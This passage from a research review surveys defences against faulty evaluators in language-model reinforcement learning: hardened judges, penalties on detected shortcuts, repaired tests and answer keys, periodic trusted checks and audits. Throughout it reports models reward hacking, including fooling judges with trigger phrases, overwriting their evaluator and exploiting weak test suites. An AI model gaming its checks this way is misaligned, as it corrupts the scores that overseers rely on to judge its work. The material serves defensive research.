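Developers can retrain a judge to reject answers known to fool it. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, the study in which half the runs against one judge collapsed, Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned judges on the triggers they found. Gupta and Joshi report that the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42 over ten runs. The retrained judges also prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives across two datasets.

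A new search still found triggers that the hardened judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The training test also covered only one policy and one judge, so a more capable policy might find the remaining triggers. Other researchers trained a judge to reject answers that had been cut short. This reduced its acceptance of stock phrases to 0.1%, but they did not train a policy against this judge.

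Another defence acts on the model under training. In a study where the model could overwrite its evaluator, researchers used contrasting pairs of sentences to find a pattern of internal activity associated with shortcuts. They then reduced the advantage of answers that showed the pattern strongly. This cut Phi-4-mini's cheating rate from 99.9% to 24.9% of answers and raised its success rate on programming problems from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the pattern while the model wrote its answers, without changing the rewards, reduced cheating only to 72.3%.

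### Why better accuracy can bring small gains

xVerify, a checker that is far more accurate than Math-Verify on a fixed test, improved the trained model's score by only 0.8 points in Gupta and Joshi's account. One reason is that the benefit of a higher J shrinks once J is already high. In the simple theory, raising J from 0.90 to 0.98 speeds up learning by about 9%, which may make no visible difference by the end of a run. The models that Plesner and colleagues trained with some groups' verdicts reversed likewise had little to gain from a better checker.

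The model can also learn to avoid a checker's mistakes. Some models learn to put their final answer in the box that Math-Verify recognises. A checker that also recognised unboxed answers would then help little, even if such answers made up much of the audit. A more accurate judge may also introduce a loophole that the old checker lacked. The fine-tuned judge, for example, learned to recognise more correct answers but then rewarded meaningless text.

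Improving the evaluator matters more when the original is poor enough to mislead the model. Plesner and colleagues' best training score was 0.704 with a judge of four billion parameters and 0.871 with one of 30 billion. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

### Repaired tests and answer keys

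Developers can fix some faults in test suites before training. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that examines 16 programs per task to predict which suites will reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the reward given to wrong programs. But in the comparison described earlier between those original tests and larger suites, better tests made almost no difference to performance on new problems. Such repairs may matter more when a model can use the same loophole on many tasks.

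An automated procedure repaired nine of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. In a different set of tasks, in which AI agents use software tools, stricter graders cut the rate of successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing honest success. These figures come mainly from evaluating finished models, so they do not show what a model would learn from the repaired graders.

Correcting answer keys often takes an expert. For their database-query experiment, Zhu and Kang had one author correct each faulty key and a second check the correction independently, repeating the process until the correction passed. Models trained on the corrected set were more accurate, as reported earlier. Gupta and Joshi found no other remedy that worked for wrong keys.

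### Occasional trusted checks

A developer who cannot use a reliable evaluator for every answer can use one periodically. Egashira and colleagues tested this in their arithmetic task by replacing the flawed checker with a perfect one on some training steps. Where accuracy had plateaued under the flawed checker, using the perfect one every ten steps let the models eventually reach about the accuracy of ideal training, though with a delay. In the setting where accuracy had collapsed, using the perfect checker every ten steps only slowed the decline, and preventing it required using the perfect checker every two steps.

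The steps between trusted checks affect the model differently in the two settings. In a plateau, the flawed checker soon rewards nearly every answer, so those steps have little effect and the model learns mostly from the trusted ones. Before a collapse, the flawed checker is still rewarding a harmful method, and nine such steps can undo what the model learned from one trusted step.

In most runs the model kept producing the trigger even when the trusted checks worked. It learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so the flawed checker's false-positive rate still rose to 1. Anyone who later relied on that checker alone could not tell the model's good answers from its bad ones.

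These checks take no extra work in arithmetic, where a program can compute every correct answer. Elsewhere they could take a lot of work. Each step in the experiment used 256 answers, so a 500-step run would require trusted verdicts on 12,800 answers if checked every ten steps, or 64,000 if checked every two. At one minute per answer, that is roughly 210 or 1,070 hours.

Choosing which problems to check can reduce the number of correct labels needed. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the reward normally came from a majority vote among the model's own answers. Providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random.

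### Keeping up with change

An audit of the model's current answers can detect a fall in J, whether a change in the answers or in the evaluator's standard caused it. The developer can check whether the standard has changed by having the evaluator regrade a fixed set of old answers.

Regular audits need many trusted verdicts. If J falls from 0.60 to 0.50, each audit needs about 270 good and 270 bad answers to distinguish the change from sampling error. When only 5% of the model's answers are bad, finding 270 of them means checking about 5,400 answers, so audits require more checking as the model improves. Cai and colleagues' method is a partial audit. It rechecks current rejections and updates the false-negative rate, but it would miss an increase in false positives.

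A developer can also update the evaluator. Gupta and Joshi report that a reward model for individual reasoning steps lost accuracy during training when its developers left it unchanged. In one comparison using rewards based on a model's confidence in its own answers, the policy learned to exploit a frozen scorer near step 100, while one that changed with the policy kept working for 150 steps. Updating does not always solve the problem, though, since this kind of reward also collapsed in longer runs by other researchers.

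Giving more weight to recent feedback has similar limits. RE-PO achieved its best win rate for Mistral-7B, 35.5%, when the newest batch had a weight of 10% in each update of a rater's estimated reliability. The win rate was 30.1% with a weight of 1%, and 31.1% when the estimate used only the newest batch. The trade-off resembles that of choosing a sliding window, but the labels came from a fixed dataset, so the experiment included no change in standards. COACH, which treats feedback as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour, comes closer to a test with a moving human standard, but its only trainer was one of its authors.

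The table summarises the tests by kind of error. An empty cell means that no study discussed here tested that combination.

| Remedy | Random errors | Systematic errors | Exploitable errors | Drifting standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting rewards for error rates | Recovered part of the lost accuracy | Helped with rejected formats, failed with wrong keys | | |
| More answers per question | Loss in accuracy persisted | | | |
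| Correcting for flipped preferences | Win rate rose from 63.3% to 71.6% at 40% flips | Worked with simulated flips that depended on the pair | | |
| Estimating rater reliability | Recovered simulated reliabilities | Mostly improved results with real raters, whose errors were probably mixed | | |
| Second opinions on rejections | | Gained 2 to 3 points | | |
| Hardened judges | | | Prevented eight collapses, but new triggers remained | |
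| Reducing rewards for detected shortcuts | | | Cut cheating from 99.9% to 24.9% | |
| Repaired tests, checkers and keys | | Correct keys helped, larger test suites made little difference | A stricter checker stopped one shortcut | |
| Occasional trusted checks | | | Every 10 steps turned plateaus into delays, every 2 prevented collapse | |
| Treating feedback as a comparison with current behaviour | | | | Taught a robot five behaviours with one expert trainer |
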